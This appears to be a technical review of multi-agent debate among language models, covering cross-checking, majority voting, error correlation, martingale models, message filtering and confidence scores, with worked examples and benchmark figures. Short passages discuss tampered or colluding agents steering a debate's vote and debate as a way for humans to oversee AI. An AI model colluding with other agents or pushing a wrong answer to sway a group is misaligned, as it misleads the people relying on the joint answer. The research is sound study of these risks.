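# Multi-agent debate as a way to make AI answers more robust: cross-checking, filtering and limited communication

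## How a debate works, what it filters and what each message costs

In multi-agent debate, several language model agents work together to produce one answer. The agents may run the same model or different ones. Each agent first answers the question alone. The agents then read one another's answers, revise their own over one or more rounds, and end with a joint answer. The hope is that they will catch one another's errors. But reading messages takes computation, and a wrong message can persuade an agent to abandon a right answer. Much of the work on debate therefore studies how to limit communication by sending fewer messages, sending them to fewer agents, or letting agents communicate less often.

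Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports research by the company GWI in which AI was an everyday tool for 81% of UK business leaders, while 56% had relied on AI output for an important decision and later found that the output was false or misleading. Some of these leaders now use one AI tool to check the facts in another's output. This is a looser form of cross-checking than debate, in which the agents that gave the answers also read each other's and revise their own.

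### One debate, step by step

Du, Li and colleagues presented an early, much-cited version of the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). They used a 2023 version of ChatGPT and, to limit computing costs, mostly kept to three agents and two rounds.

Du and colleagues print a debate between two agents on one of their questions, 4 + 23 × 6 + 24 − 24 × 12. Multiplication comes first, so the answer is 4 + 138 + 24 − 288 = −122. The first agent answers −244 and shows no working. The second writes out both multiplications and gets −122. Suppose a third agent joins them, works strictly from left to right, and gets 1,944. One agent in three is now right, and a vote at this point would be useless because all three answers are different.

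The program that runs the debate then copies the other agents' replies into each agent's next prompt and adds a request: "Use these opinions carefully as additional advice, can you provide an updated answer?" The prompt doesn't mark any reply as correct, so an agent can judge the replies only by their content. In this case, that is one worked solution and some numbers with faulty working or none.

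Each agent then revises its answer. In the printed debate, the first agent drops −244, works through the sum in the right order and gets −122. The second agent recalculates, gets −122 again and notes that this contradicts a peer's answer. The imagined third agent receives the same worked solution. If it follows the steps, all three agents now have −122, and another round would only confirm that answer.

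Du and colleagues do not hold a final vote. They found that the agents almost always converged on a single answer, though they note that this is not guaranteed. Later designs often end with a vote. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) take the most common answer after the last round and break ties by adding up the agents' stated confidence in each tied answer.

If the third agent in the example had also opened with −244, the wrong answer would have led two to one, and a vote would have chosen it. Debate could still have led the group to the right answer if the two wrong agents had checked the worked solution instead of following the majority. But the agent with the right answer could also have given in to the other two.

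Du and colleagues report debates in which every agent starts out wrong and the group still ends up right, as well as debates that fail. In one failure, the agents have to work out how many toys an hour the fifth member of a team makes. The five workers finish a ten-hour shift 20 toys short of an order for 400. Two of them make 6 toys an hour and two make 4. Those four make 200 toys and the whole team makes 380, so the fifth makes 180, or 18 an hour. The two agents' first answers are 22 and 2. After one exchange, the first agent's answer is 7 and the second's is 18, which is correct. After the next exchange, both answer 3.6, so they end in agreement on a wrong answer even though one of them had reached the right one.

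The wording of the prompt also affects the debate. Du and colleagues compared a prompt that asked agents for an update "based off the opinion of other agents" with one that presented those opinions as additional advice. With the second prompt, agents kept their own solutions for longer, agreed more slowly and gave better final answers. Du and colleagues describe the models as rather "agreeable" and suspect that training on human feedback is part of the reason. Accuracy on arithmetic rose with more agents and more rounds, but hardly changed after the fourth round.

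### Checking, filtering and what counts as robust

A revision prompt asks an agent to check both its own earlier answer (self-evaluation) and a peer's (cross-verification). When the first agent changes its answer from −244 to −122, we can't tell from the new number which check led to the correction. The agent may have spotted its mistake by reading the second agent's steps, or it may simply have done the sum correctly on a second try.

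Filtering means dropping some messages before any agent reads them. The basic procedure of Du and colleagues has no filter, so every agent gets every reply. In the arithmetic debate, a filter might drop the reply −244 because it comes without working, and pass on the rest. Filtering depends on what each message contains, whereas a sparse communication network sets in advance which agents receive whose messages.

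People also say that debate "filters out" invented facts, meaning that cross-checking changes what the final text contains, not that it removes messages. Du and colleagues had agents write short biographies of computer scientists and found that the agents tended to disagree on facts the model was unsure of, and then to leave those facts out. The accuracy score rose from 66.0% for one agent to 73.8% after debate. However, ChatGPT marked the biographies against a fixed list of facts, so it could miss inventions outside the list, and Du and colleagues say that many facts in the debated biographies were still wrong.

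Whether a round of revision helps comes down to two rates, which Bertalanič and Fortuna define. The vulnerability rate, v, is the probability that an agent with a right answer has a wrong one after the round. The recovery rate, r, is the probability that an agent with a wrong answer has a right one. If a share p of the agents is right beforehand, the share afterwards is

p(1 − v) + (1 − p)r,

and this is larger than p only if (1 − p)r > pv. With one agent in three right, recovery has to be just over half as large as vulnerability. With four agents in five right, it has to be more than four times as large. The better the agents are to begin with, the more they stand to lose from being easily persuaded. (The formula gives the average agent's accuracy. A vote taken afterwards can come out better or worse than that.)

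"Robust" can mean several things in this literature, and a method that is robust in one sense may be fragile in another.

- **Random errors.** An agent slips on a multiplication, and another agent, on another day, would not. Slips of this kind scatter over many wrong answers, so even a plain vote removes a good number of them. It does much less about a mistake that every copy of the model tends to make.
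- **Redundant or irrelevant messages.** Nine peers repeat one argument, or a long explanation wanders off the question. Du and colleagues noticed that in long debates the models mostly attended to the latest messages. Bertalanič and Fortuna test for the problem directly by feeding agents their peers' reasoning about unrelated questions.
- **Malicious participants.** Someone has tampered with an agent, or instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. Its errors do not scatter. It can pick the most plausible wrong answer and defend it in every round.

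A rule that passes on only the most common answer deals well with a single agent's mistake, but it lets a group of colluding agents control the debate if the group is large enough to make its answer the most common.

### Counting what the agents read

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one. Bandwidth, the limit on communication in a debate, can refer to the tokens read, the messages passed or the links open in a round. The reading is easy to work out. If each of N agents reads K messages of L tokens, then in every revision round the group reads

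N × K × L tokens.

Bertalanič and Fortuna use ten agents, let each of them read all nine peers, and cut every peer's explanation to 140 tokens. The agents therefore read 10 × 9 × 140 = 12,600 tokens of explanations a round. If each agent read only two peers, the total would be 10 × 2 × 140 = 2,800.

Adding agents increases the total number of tokens read most when every agent reads every other agent's messages, because K is then N − 1 and the total grows roughly with the square of N. Twenty agents in a full network read 53,200 tokens a round, more than four times as many as ten. If each agent reads messages from only two peers, twenty agents read 5,600 tokens, twice as many as ten.

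Shortening messages also saves tokens. Agents in the same experiments could write up to 350 tokens on a mathematics problem, and passing on the full text would bring the round to as many as 31,500 tokens. But shortening a message may remove the step where the reasoning went wrong.

In debates with five or more agents, Du and colleagues instead had ChatGPT summarise the replies first. How much this saves depends on whether the agents share a summary. If one 140-token summary serves all ten agents, the summariser reads ten messages and each agent reads one, which again comes to 2,800 tokens. If every agent gets its own summary of its nine peers, the summariser has to read the 12,600 tokens itself, which shifts the reading from the agents to the summariser without reducing it. Du and colleagues found that summaries improved accuracy compared with pasting in the full replies.

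These sums leave out the question, the instructions, an agent's copy of its own last answer, and the tokens it writes. Bertalanič and Fortuna's measured totals include them, and show that debate uses 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as the same agents revising alone.

### What debate has to beat

Almost any procedure that uses more computation will look good compared with a single quick answer. Qian (2026) points out more generally in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* that the choice of baseline determines what an improvement can establish.

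A single answer from a single agent is the weakest baseline. Beating it shows that the extra agents, rounds and messages helped as a whole, but not which of them helped. A majority vote over the agents' independent first answers is a stronger baseline because it keeps the extra agents and removes everything after their first answers. Self-consistency samples one model many times and takes the most frequent answer. When all the debaters are copies of one model with the same prompt, this is the same as the majority vote, except that the experimenter can draw as many samples as the debate's budget allows.

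Comparing debate with isolated self-correction tests whether exchanging messages helps. In isolated self-correction, each agent goes through the same rounds and sees its own previous answer, but no messages from its peers. If debate does better, the peers' messages are the likely reason; otherwise, the exchange was unnecessary.

For ten agents, three rounds (the first of them independent) and 140-token messages, the bill looks like this:

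| Procedure | Answers written | Tokens of peer messages read |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 0 |
| Majority vote on first answers | 10 | 0 |
| Isolated self-correction | 30 | 0 |
| Debate, each agent hears two peers | 30 | 5,600 |
| Debate, everyone hears everyone | 30 | 25,200 |

The original results look rather different against these baselines. On a hundred arithmetic problems, Du and colleagues measured 67.0% for one agent, 72.1% for one agent that reflected on its own answer, 69.0% for a majority vote of three and 81.8% for debate. On a hundred grade-school word problems, the figures in the same order were 77.0%, 75.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. The arithmetic gain is large, but the four-point lead over voting on the word problems is about one standard error for a test that short, so it could easily be luck.

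The comparison also lacks a baseline in which three agents have the same chance to revise but don't see each other's answers. The vote used three answers, the debate used at least six, and the reflecting agent worked alone. The 2023 results therefore show that debate beat one round of voting on arithmetic, but not how much seeing each other's answers contributed.

### Debate before a judge

In all the debates described so far, the agents themselves produce the answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had earlier proposed a different kind of debate, meant to help a person supervise AI systems on questions too hard for that person to check unaided. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, which makes the game zero-sum. The debate is mainly a training method.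 Once the agents have learned to play, they can give their answers without debating.

Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat whether this is true in a given setting as an empirical question. If it is, an agent does best by telling the truth, because its opponent benefits from finding the flaw in a false claim.

An example about counting primes shows how a weak judge could settle a question far beyond its powers. Alice states how many primes there are up to some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too. Bob says which half, Alice splits that half again, and they repeat this until the disputed range contains a single number, which the judge can test. If Bob plays well, Alice loses with a false total even though nobody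 has gone through the whole range.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time (a running time that grows moderately with the size of the question) can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They offer the result only as an analogy, since people are not algorithms and trained models do not play perfectly. In their only experiment, which was small, two agents revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that acted as judge. With six pixels shown, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

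The two kinds of debate reward opposite behaviour. The procedure of Du and colleagues is meant to get agents to abandon their answers for better ones, whereas an agent that switches its line of argument in the judged game concedes. Success in the judged game is measured by how often the judge reaches the truth, not by whether the debaters agree.

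## What the theory predicts: shared errors and the limits of exchanging answers

The argument for asking several agents instead of one is older than computers. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a jury reaches the right verdict by majority vote. Take five agents facing a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability 0.6, and one agent's error makes another's no more likely. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are, which happens with probability

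10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683.

By Condorcet's jury theorem, if agents err independently and each is right with probability 0.6, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. With 25 agents it is 0.846. If each agent is right with probability only 0.4, a majority of five is right with probability 0.317, and adding agents lowers that probability towards zero.

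When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one doesn't need half the votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that a large enough group almost always votes correctly as long as each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other single answer. Suppose each agent gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. Five of them vote correctly 51% of the time, if chance settles the ties. (The guarantee itself only starts above 100 agents with these numbers, though Choi and colleagues add a sharper version for small groups.)

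### When agents make the same mistakes

Copies of one language model have the same training behind them, so they tend to have the same misconceptions. Error correlation, ρ, is 0 when one agent's error tells us nothing about another's and 1 when agents always go wrong together. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, use it to work out an effective number of agents:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

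At ρ = 0.5, eight agents count as 8 / 4.5, or about 1.8 independent ones, and eighty count as about 1.98. However large the group, the number stays below 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

The formula applies to averages, not votes. Nguyen and colleagues treat each response as a noisy estimate of the true answer. They assume that the estimates are unbiased, with the same variance σ², and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The average of N such estimates has variance (σ²/N)(1 + (N − 1)ρ), and N_eff is the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance. Unbiasedness is a strong assumption here, because if every agent has the same misconception, the average will be biased too.

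In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the effective number to votes. They prove that a vote among K possible answers is wrong with probability at most K / (N_eff × Δ²), where Δ is the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong one. For Condorcet's five agents, K is 2 and Δ is 0.2, so the bound is 50 / N_eff. This is informative only if it is below 1, which requires an effective number above 50 and therefore a correlation below 0.02. At ρ = 0.5 the theorem still holds, but the bound is above 1 and so gives no information.

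How well a vote does depends on how the shared errors are spread over the questions, and a single ρ can't capture that. Here are two groups in which every agent is right 60% of the time and every pair has a correlation of exactly 0.5:

- In one group, the agents all give the same answer on half of the questions, as if one agent had spoken for everyone, and answer independently on the other half. Five of them vote correctly 64% of the time, and a very large group 80% of the time.
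- In the other, the agents always answer independently, but 60% of the questions are easy (each agent is right 88% of the time) and 40% are traps (each is right 18% of the time). Five of them vote correctly 61% of the time, and a very large group only 60%, because on the traps every added agent makes the wrong majority more secure.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, study a related case, in which agents approve or reject a claim and their errors can be more correlated on false claims than on true ones. In their model each agent's judgment is part shared and part its own, and ρ measures the shared part. However large the majority, its error never falls below

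Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where p is one agent's accuracy and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose agents are 80% accurate on both kinds of claim, with ρ = 0.3 on true claims and 0.9 on false ones. An endless committee then wrongly rejects 6% of true claims but wrongly accepts 19% of false ones, hardly better than a single agent's 20%. Someone who used the average correlation of 0.6 would expect 14% for both.

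This can also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than a split one. In the extreme case of the example, five agents judge true claims independently but all give the same verdict on a false claim. All five approve a true claim 33% of the time and a false claim 20% of the time, so unanimous approval is only weak evidence that a claim is true. Exactly four approve a true claim 41% of the time but never a false one, so a four-to-one vote for approval would show that the claim is true. Li and Hai cite the less extreme version of this effect as a reason to choose the voting threshold from measured errors.

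All of this concerns agents that vote without talking. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI agents' reasoning, describes the step from its voting result to debate between language models as "a modeling assumption, not a theorem." Explaining what talking adds requires an account of how an agent changes its mind.

### Why exchanging answers need not help

Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with 6 counts for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one answers correctly with probability 6/10. (Formally, it draws its answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those counts as parameters, then draws an answer from those probabilities.) When an agent reads a peer's answer, it adds one count for that answer.

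Suppose the peer is also right with probability 0.6. If the peer's answer is right, the agent's belief in the right answer rises to 7/11. If it is wrong, the belief falls to 6/11. On average the belief becomes

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 6.6/11 = 0.6,

which is where it started. The same thing happens with any number of messages. An agent with S counts, a share p of them right, reads n messages that are each right with probability p. It can expect to have pS + pn right counts out of S + n, and the ratio is still p. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value a martingale. The fortune of a gambler in a fair game is the usual example. A particular debate may go well or badly, but the model gives no reason to expect improvement.

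The proof assumes that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. This holds for identical agents that all read one another and for agents that read only their own earlier answers, so in this model debate and isolated self-correction have the same average accuracy.

Differences between agents don't create a gain for the group either. When an agent with counts of 6 and 4 exchanges answers with one that has 8 and 2, the weaker agent's expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.618, the stronger agent's falls from 0.8 to 0.782, and the average stays at 0.7. Choi and colleagues prove that the expected average stays the same for any fully connected agents whose counts add up to the same total. Individual beliefs can also drift in a sparse network. In their example, a ring of four agents where only one answers correctly at first, the expected rises and falls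 in the next round cancel out.

In terms of Bertalanič and Fortuna's recovery and vulnerability rates, the martingale is the case where as many agents switch to the right answer as switch away from it.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the majority vote "does essentially all the work." The theorem, however, covers the average agent's belief, not the vote taken after the debate, which also depends on how alike the agents have become. If five agents with counts of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one each read all five first answers, their average accuracy stays at 60%, but they now share the same evidence and so tend to err together. The vote's accuracy falls from 68.3% before the exchange to 67.5% after it. For agents that start at 40%, it rises from 31.7% to 32.5%. Both changes are small, but the model predicts that exchanging answers makes the vote less accurate when agents are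 right more often than not.

### Debate against voting

Choi and colleagues then compared the two on seven benchmarks: arithmetic, grade-school word problems, professional medicine, formal logic, two tests of common sense, and a test of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. They used five copies of one small open model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B. The debates ran for two, three or five rounds of exchange and ended in a vote. Average accuracy over the seven benchmarks was as follows.

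| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote of five | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, full network, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, full network, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate, sparse network, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting scores higher than debate overall with both Qwen and Llama, and longer debates mostly do worse. Qwen's lead for voting comes entirely from the two mathematics tests. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. Averaged over the other five benchmarks, the two-round debate in a full network beat the vote by about one percentage point. With Llama, the vote was still ahead on those five.

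Choi and colleagues ran smaller tests with a larger Qwen model and with three GPT-4 agents, and found that voting and debate scored about the same. When the agents played different professions, voting still scored higher on word problems, but debate scored higher on medicine, 84.2% to 82.4%.

They compared two ways of extracting the agents' final answers. With the rule Du and colleagues used, debate beat voting on the word problems, 75.3% to 67.0%, but the rule marked some correct answers wrong. When the agents had to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting beat debate, 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of debate's advantage over voting in earlier work may therefore have come from tidier formatting.

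The direct evidence for the martingale is more mixed than the evidence in the benchmark table. Choi and colleagues plot the average accuracy of the five agents from round to round and call the lines essentially flat. Qwen's lines are flat on medicine and common sense, but on formal logic its average falls from 49.4% in the first debate round to 40.5% in the fifth. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent gets 81.4% right, while the five debaters average 54.0% in the first recorded round and about 49% after that. Most of the drop therefore seems to happen before the line flattens, though the comparison is rough because the single-agent runs were separate. A martingale rules out steady decline as well as steady improvement, so the martingale model seems too favorable to debate for Qwen on arithmetic and logic.

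They also tried to bias the debate toward correct answers. In one version, an agent that had given the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Qwen's average rose to 82.9% after five rounds in a full network, well above the vote. Nobody can use this rule in practice because it requires knowing the right answer. It would probably also help agents that never exchanged a message, since an agent that got the right answer by luck on a retry would then keep it. In a usable version, agents kept answers that matched the previous majority. This raised the score for two-round debate from 73.3% to 76.3% in this set of runs, still just short of the vote.

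### What could tilt the exchange

The martingale depends on right and wrong messages having equal pull. Return to the agent with counts of 6 and 4, and let a right message count double while a wrong one still counts once. The expected belief is now

0.6 × 8/12 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.618.

Several papers propose ways to get this kind of asymmetry without knowing the answer in advance.

**Confidence.** In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) weight each message by its sender's stated confidence. They argue that belief in the right answer then rises on average, provided that right answers carry more confidence than wrong ones. If right messages have a weight of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.6, the expected belief in the example rises from 0.600 to 0.606. If the sender is overconfident and attaches 0.9 to everything, the gain disappears and the belief stays at 0.600.

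One step in the proof is loose because it treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. Suppose right messages have a weight of either 1 or almost 0, with equal chances, and wrong ones always have a weight of 0.49. Right messages are then more confident on average, as the theorem requires, yet the expected belief falls very slightly below 0.6. The result holds when right messages are clearly more confident, but not in every case that meets the stated condition.

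**Private critique.** Real agents also read the reasoning in a message and may find a mistake in it. Liu and colleagues model this as extra counts that an agent adds after its own check. The critique helps if the share of its counts on the right answer is larger than the agent's current belief in that answer. In the example, suppose the agent reads one message and then adds one count of critique, of which 0.8 goes to the right answer on average. Its expected belief in the right answer is then (6 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 12, or 0.617.

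Each further round adds less, because new counts weigh less against those the agent already has. If the critique stays 0.2 ahead of the agent's belief, the first round adds 1.7 percentage points and the tenth adds 0.7. Liu and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. They suggest that agents meanwhile become more alike, which weakens the final vote. They also suggest that the two effects explain why debates often peak early and then get worse.

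**Diverse first answers.** Zhu and colleagues also propose drawing ten first answers and starting the debate with five chosen to include as many different answers as possible. This makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer. To prove that the method helps, they assume that a debate is never less likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers, which is most of what the proof needs to show.

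The counting model gives a reason to doubt that selecting varied messages always helps. Suppose seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are all different. The selection keeps one copy of each distinct answer and fills the last place with another right one, so only two of the five opening messages are right. If an agent began with 7 right counts and 3 wrong ones, reading these messages lowers its share of right counts from 0.7 to 0.6. Variety helps when the right answer is rare but can hurt when it is common, unless agents can tell good messages from bad.

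**Evidence about a shared concept.** Hu and colleagues (2025), whose argument Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, restate, reach a more hopeful conclusion from a different model. They suppose that a hidden concept lies behind every answer, such as the correct way to read the question. Each agent works out which concept is likely from the replies it sees, and answers accordingly. They prove that debate can beat a vote on the first answers under three conditions:

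1. Once the concept is known, an agent's next reply doesn't depend on the question or the earlier replies.
2. At least one first reply fits the true concept better than it fits any other. Hu and colleagues call this reply a correct seed.
3. Some further regularity conditions hold, which Yoa and colleagues describe as mild.

The arithmetic question from Du and colleagues shows how a minority can win. The right concept is "multiply first" and the wrong one is "work from left to right." Suppose two replies are each twice as likely under the wrong concept, while one carefully worked reply is ten times as likely under the right one. An agent that starts from even odds and weighs all three arrives at 10 to 4 in favour of multiplying first, whereas a vote would go two to one for working from left to right. But if each wrong reply were four times as likely under the wrong concept, the odds would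 be 16 to 10 in favour of the wrong concept. The two wrong replies may also come from a single misconception, and an agent that treats them as separate pieces of evidence then counts it twice. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) concludes from this kind of model that diverse replies can strengthen a correct hypothesis, while correlated ones entrench a shared mistake.

Yoa and colleagues regard the two theories as compatible because, in their view, symmetric exchange is neutral and a correct seed makes it corrective. This slightly overstates the seed's role. In the counting model, a right answer is often present too, but it doesn't help because it counts the same as any other answer. Hu and colleagues' model also assumes that agents can recognise a better reply when they read one.

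Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state this requirement exactly in *When Debate Helps*. Checking raises belief in the right answer if and only if it gives that answer a larger share of support than it already has. This is the same inequality as Liu and colleagues' condition on private critique. Zhao and colleagues also split debate's gain over voting into three measurable parts: right minority answers that win after debate, right answers that nobody had at the start, and right majorities that debate overturns.

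Suppose a majority vote gets 70 of 100 questions right. On another 15, a minority of agents has the right answer, and on the last 15 no agent does. If debate corrects the result on 40% of the questions where a minority was right and 10% of those where no agent was, but overturns 5% of the correct majorities, the net gain is 6 + 1.5 − 3.5 = 4 questions. If it overturns 11% of the correct majorities, the 7.7 questions lost slightly outweigh the 7.5 gained.

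These models leave out agents with a reason to mislead. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) instead models how much information a judge can get from debaters' messages beyond what their first answers provide.

### Which assumptions real agents meet

The independence assumption fails badly. Li and Hai estimate that the typical correlation is close to 1 between repeated samples of one model and about 0.6 between models from different families. Condorcet's figures are therefore only an upper limit for a group of copies.

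Whether agents merely count messages seems to depend on the model. Zhao and colleagues found no upward drift in debates between copies of Qwen2.5-3B, as the martingale predicts, but a lasting gain over voting with the newer Qwen3-4B. In their main comparison, four Qwen3-4B agents debated and the group's answer came from the third round. Debate averaged 74.8% over eight tests, against 71.6% for a vote of 20 samples with a matched budget. Most of that lead comes from one set of 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Without that set, the lead is 0.8 points. The overall result is still better for debate than the one Choi and colleagues got from older models, and it fits the idea that some models can check what they read.

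Models had to be trained before their stated confidence was useful in debate. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B to state a confidence from 0 to 10 and to take account of their peers' confidence. During training, agents stopped responding to one another and wrote only a final answer, so the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical." The trained debaters beat a majority vote by an average of 1.6 percentage points with Qwen and 2.2 with Llama over the eight reported results. However, the vote appears to come from the untrained models. Comparing the debaters with a vote among the trained agents' first answers would show how much of the gain depends on debate.

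Better evidence comes from a test in which both kinds of debater started from the same first answers. The trained Qwen agents corrected more of the wrong answers and kept more of the right ones, as the theorem on confidence requires.

Agents often start a debate with the same answer. Five ordinary first answers from Qwen contained 1.45 distinct answers on average. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, didn't help. Qwen often gave the same answer in Chinese or Korean instead of a different answer. Choosing five answers out of ten raised the average to 1.61. It also raised the share of questions on which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79% to 91%.

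The effect on final accuracy was less impressive. Debates that began this way beat the vote on six of the eight results for Qwen and five for Llama, but on the broadest test, which covers 57 subjects, both models scored about two points below the vote. These debates also used ten first answers, while the vote used five. Across 26,624 ordinary debates, the correlation between the diversity of the first answers and the gain from debate was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. Both are statistically significant in a sample that large, but the higher one accounts for only half a percent of the variation in gains.

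The same data limit how often Hu and colleagues' seed can be present. With ordinary sampling, none of the five agents had the right answer on 21% of questions for Qwen and 26% for Llama. A seed must also point clearly to the true concept, which a lucky guess doesn't, so seeds are probably rarer than right answers. Their independence condition is harder to defend. An agent that copies a number because most of its peers gave it is responding to the earlier replies themselves, whatever it has concluded about the concept behind them.

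Liu and colleagues train models directly for private critique. Their method gives a model two of its own solutions to a mathematics problem, often with different answers, and rewards it for reaching the correct answer. They report better debates among five agents after a single round of exchange. They also report that the model became better at solving problems alone. Better first answers would make debates more accurate even if the agents were no better at judging one another's work.

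## Benchmark tests of filters that choose which answers are passed on

If exchanging answers helps only when correct messages influence agents more than wrong ones, the most direct remedy is to block some messages. Because the filter has to work without knowing which messages are correct, it must rely on something observable. Researchers have tried filtering by the agents' own judgment of each message, the model's confidence when writing it, and how much it disagrees with the other messages.

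### Asking the model which messages are wrong

*Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to filter messages between rounds of debate. In subjective masking, the model labels every message from the previous round YES, NO or NOT SURE, and messages labelled NO are removed before the agents revise their answers. A strict version also removes messages labelled NOT SURE, and a lenient one keeps them. All the agents run the same model, so one set of labels is used for the whole group. Objective masking uses no labels and keeps only the message with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model rates its own words.

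The argument for masking uses a simple model in which an agent that reads N wrong messages gives the right answer with probability e^(−αN), where a larger α means that wrong messages mislead it more easily. In this model, removing a wrong message always helps. At α = 0.2, for example, an agent is right 67% of the time after two wrong messages and 82% after one. But the formula doesn't include right messages, so it leaves out the harm of deleting one by mistake. According to the formula, a mask that deleted every message would make every agent right every time.

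In the tests, three agents each gave a first answer and revised it once. With Qwen2.5-7B, subjective masking raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 55.6% to 56.8% and lowered it on grade-school word problems from 91.8% to 89.0%. Neither change is large compared with the variation between runs, where standard deviations were two to four points. The verdicts were least reliable on the hardest questions. Qwen2.5-7B caught every wrong message on 71.4% of the word problems, but on none of the problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest.

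Objective masking did better with a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, raising the debate score on the competition problems from 71.2% to 80.2%. A plain vote over six independent answers scored 82.0% on the same problems and used fewer tokens. Objective masking uses about 30% fewer tokens than unfiltered debate, while subjective masking typically uses 13% to 41% more because the model has to read everything again to judge it.

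Two other groups have since tested masking and got worse results. In *Remember and Reweight*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that masking scored on average roughly four to seven points below unfiltered debate with each of their three main models. Nguyen and colleagues tested a variant that kept the more confident half of the messages instead of a single one, and it scored below unfiltered debate with three of four models. These results call for some caution because both groups were testing a rival to their own method. Even so, Tian and colleagues' own gains over unfiltered debate were uneven, and a vote often beat both masking and unfiltered debate.

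### What a confidence score measures

Confidence scores of the kind used here start from the probability that the model gave to each token as it wrote. Nguyen and colleagues use the average negative log-likelihood:

ANLL = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | question and earlier tokens),

where the sum runs over the T tokens of the answer. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The ANLL is (0.105 + 0.916) / 2, or 0.51. A lower score means more confidence, and a model certain of every token would score 0.

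Perplexity is e raised to the ANLL, here 1.67. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, use e raised to minus the ANLL, here 0.6, which is a kind of average probability per token. All three numbers rank messages in the same order if they cover the same tokens. But Lin and Hooi count only the tokens of the final answer, whereas fluent working also lowers the perplexity of a whole reply. Both scores measure how predictable the words were to the model that wrote them, so a common misconception can score very well.

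Lin and Hooi's method discards no replies, although Nguyen and colleagues describe it as discarding those with low confidence. Each message includes a confidence score from 0 to 100, and agents are prompted to pay special attention to the scores. The score comes either from the token probabilities or from the model's own stated confidence. Before the debates, Lin and Hooi calibrate the scores on separate questions. Their most dependable calibration method, Platt scaling, fits a curve from the raw score to the probability that the answer is right.

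In these debates, two agents running different models take turns speaking. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B reached 78.3% without confidence scores and 83.3% with calibrated ones. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the version with scores takes the more confident agent's final answer, while the version without them takes a vote. When two agents disagree, a vote amounts to a random choice, so the baseline is the average of their final accuracies, 79.8% and 76.7%. With calibrated scores, the two agents averaged 82.4%. About four of the five points therefore come from the agents' revised answers being more accurate, and about one from the way the final answer is chosen.

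Calibrating the token probabilities mattered a good deal. When GPT-4o-mini debated Phi-4 on the same exam, accuracy was 80.5% without any confidence scores, 80.1% with uncalibrated probabilities and 83.5% with calibrated ones. When only one agent was right, that agent had the higher raw score 60.8% of the time before the first exchange but only 27.3% after it. With Platt scaling, the figures were 66.8% and 57.5%. Confidence that the models stated in words worked better without calibration, at 82.9%. Zhu and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead of a separate calibration step.

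Tests by Nguyen and colleagues support the same conclusion. Adding only the raw ANLL to each message changed average accuracy by between −1.4 and +1.1 points, depending on the model.

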